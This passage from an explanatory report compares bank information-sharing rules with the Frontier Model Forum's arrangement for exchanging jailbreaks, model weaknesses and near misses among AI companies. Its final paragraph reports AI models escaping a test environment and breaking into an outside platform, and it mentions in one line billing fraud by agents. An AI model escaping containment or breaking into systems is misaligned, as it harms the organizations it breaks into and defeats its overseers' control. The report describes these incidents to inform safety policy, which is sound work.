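| Who can take part | Eligible financial institutions that register | The six member companies |
| What they share | Information on suspected laundering, terrorist financing and fraud | Weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities |
| Basis | A federal law that limits liability | A voluntary agreement with rules on confidentiality and competition law |
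| Permitted use | Includes decisions about customers' accounts | Nine safety and security purposes, including monitoring for misuse |

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security weaknesses, but it doesn't say how many cases this helped to detect. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would also use the forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The agreement deliberately covers only the most serious risks, so it seems to exclude ordinary billing fraud by agents at two providers.

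The forum distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government body after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. It warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The forum also recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs that don't meet a reporting threshold. Its members would benefit from light reporting duties, but too many minor reports could hide the serious ones, as may have happened with banks.

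Public disclosure can help other companies find their own incidents, even without a formal channel. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later. Within a day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.
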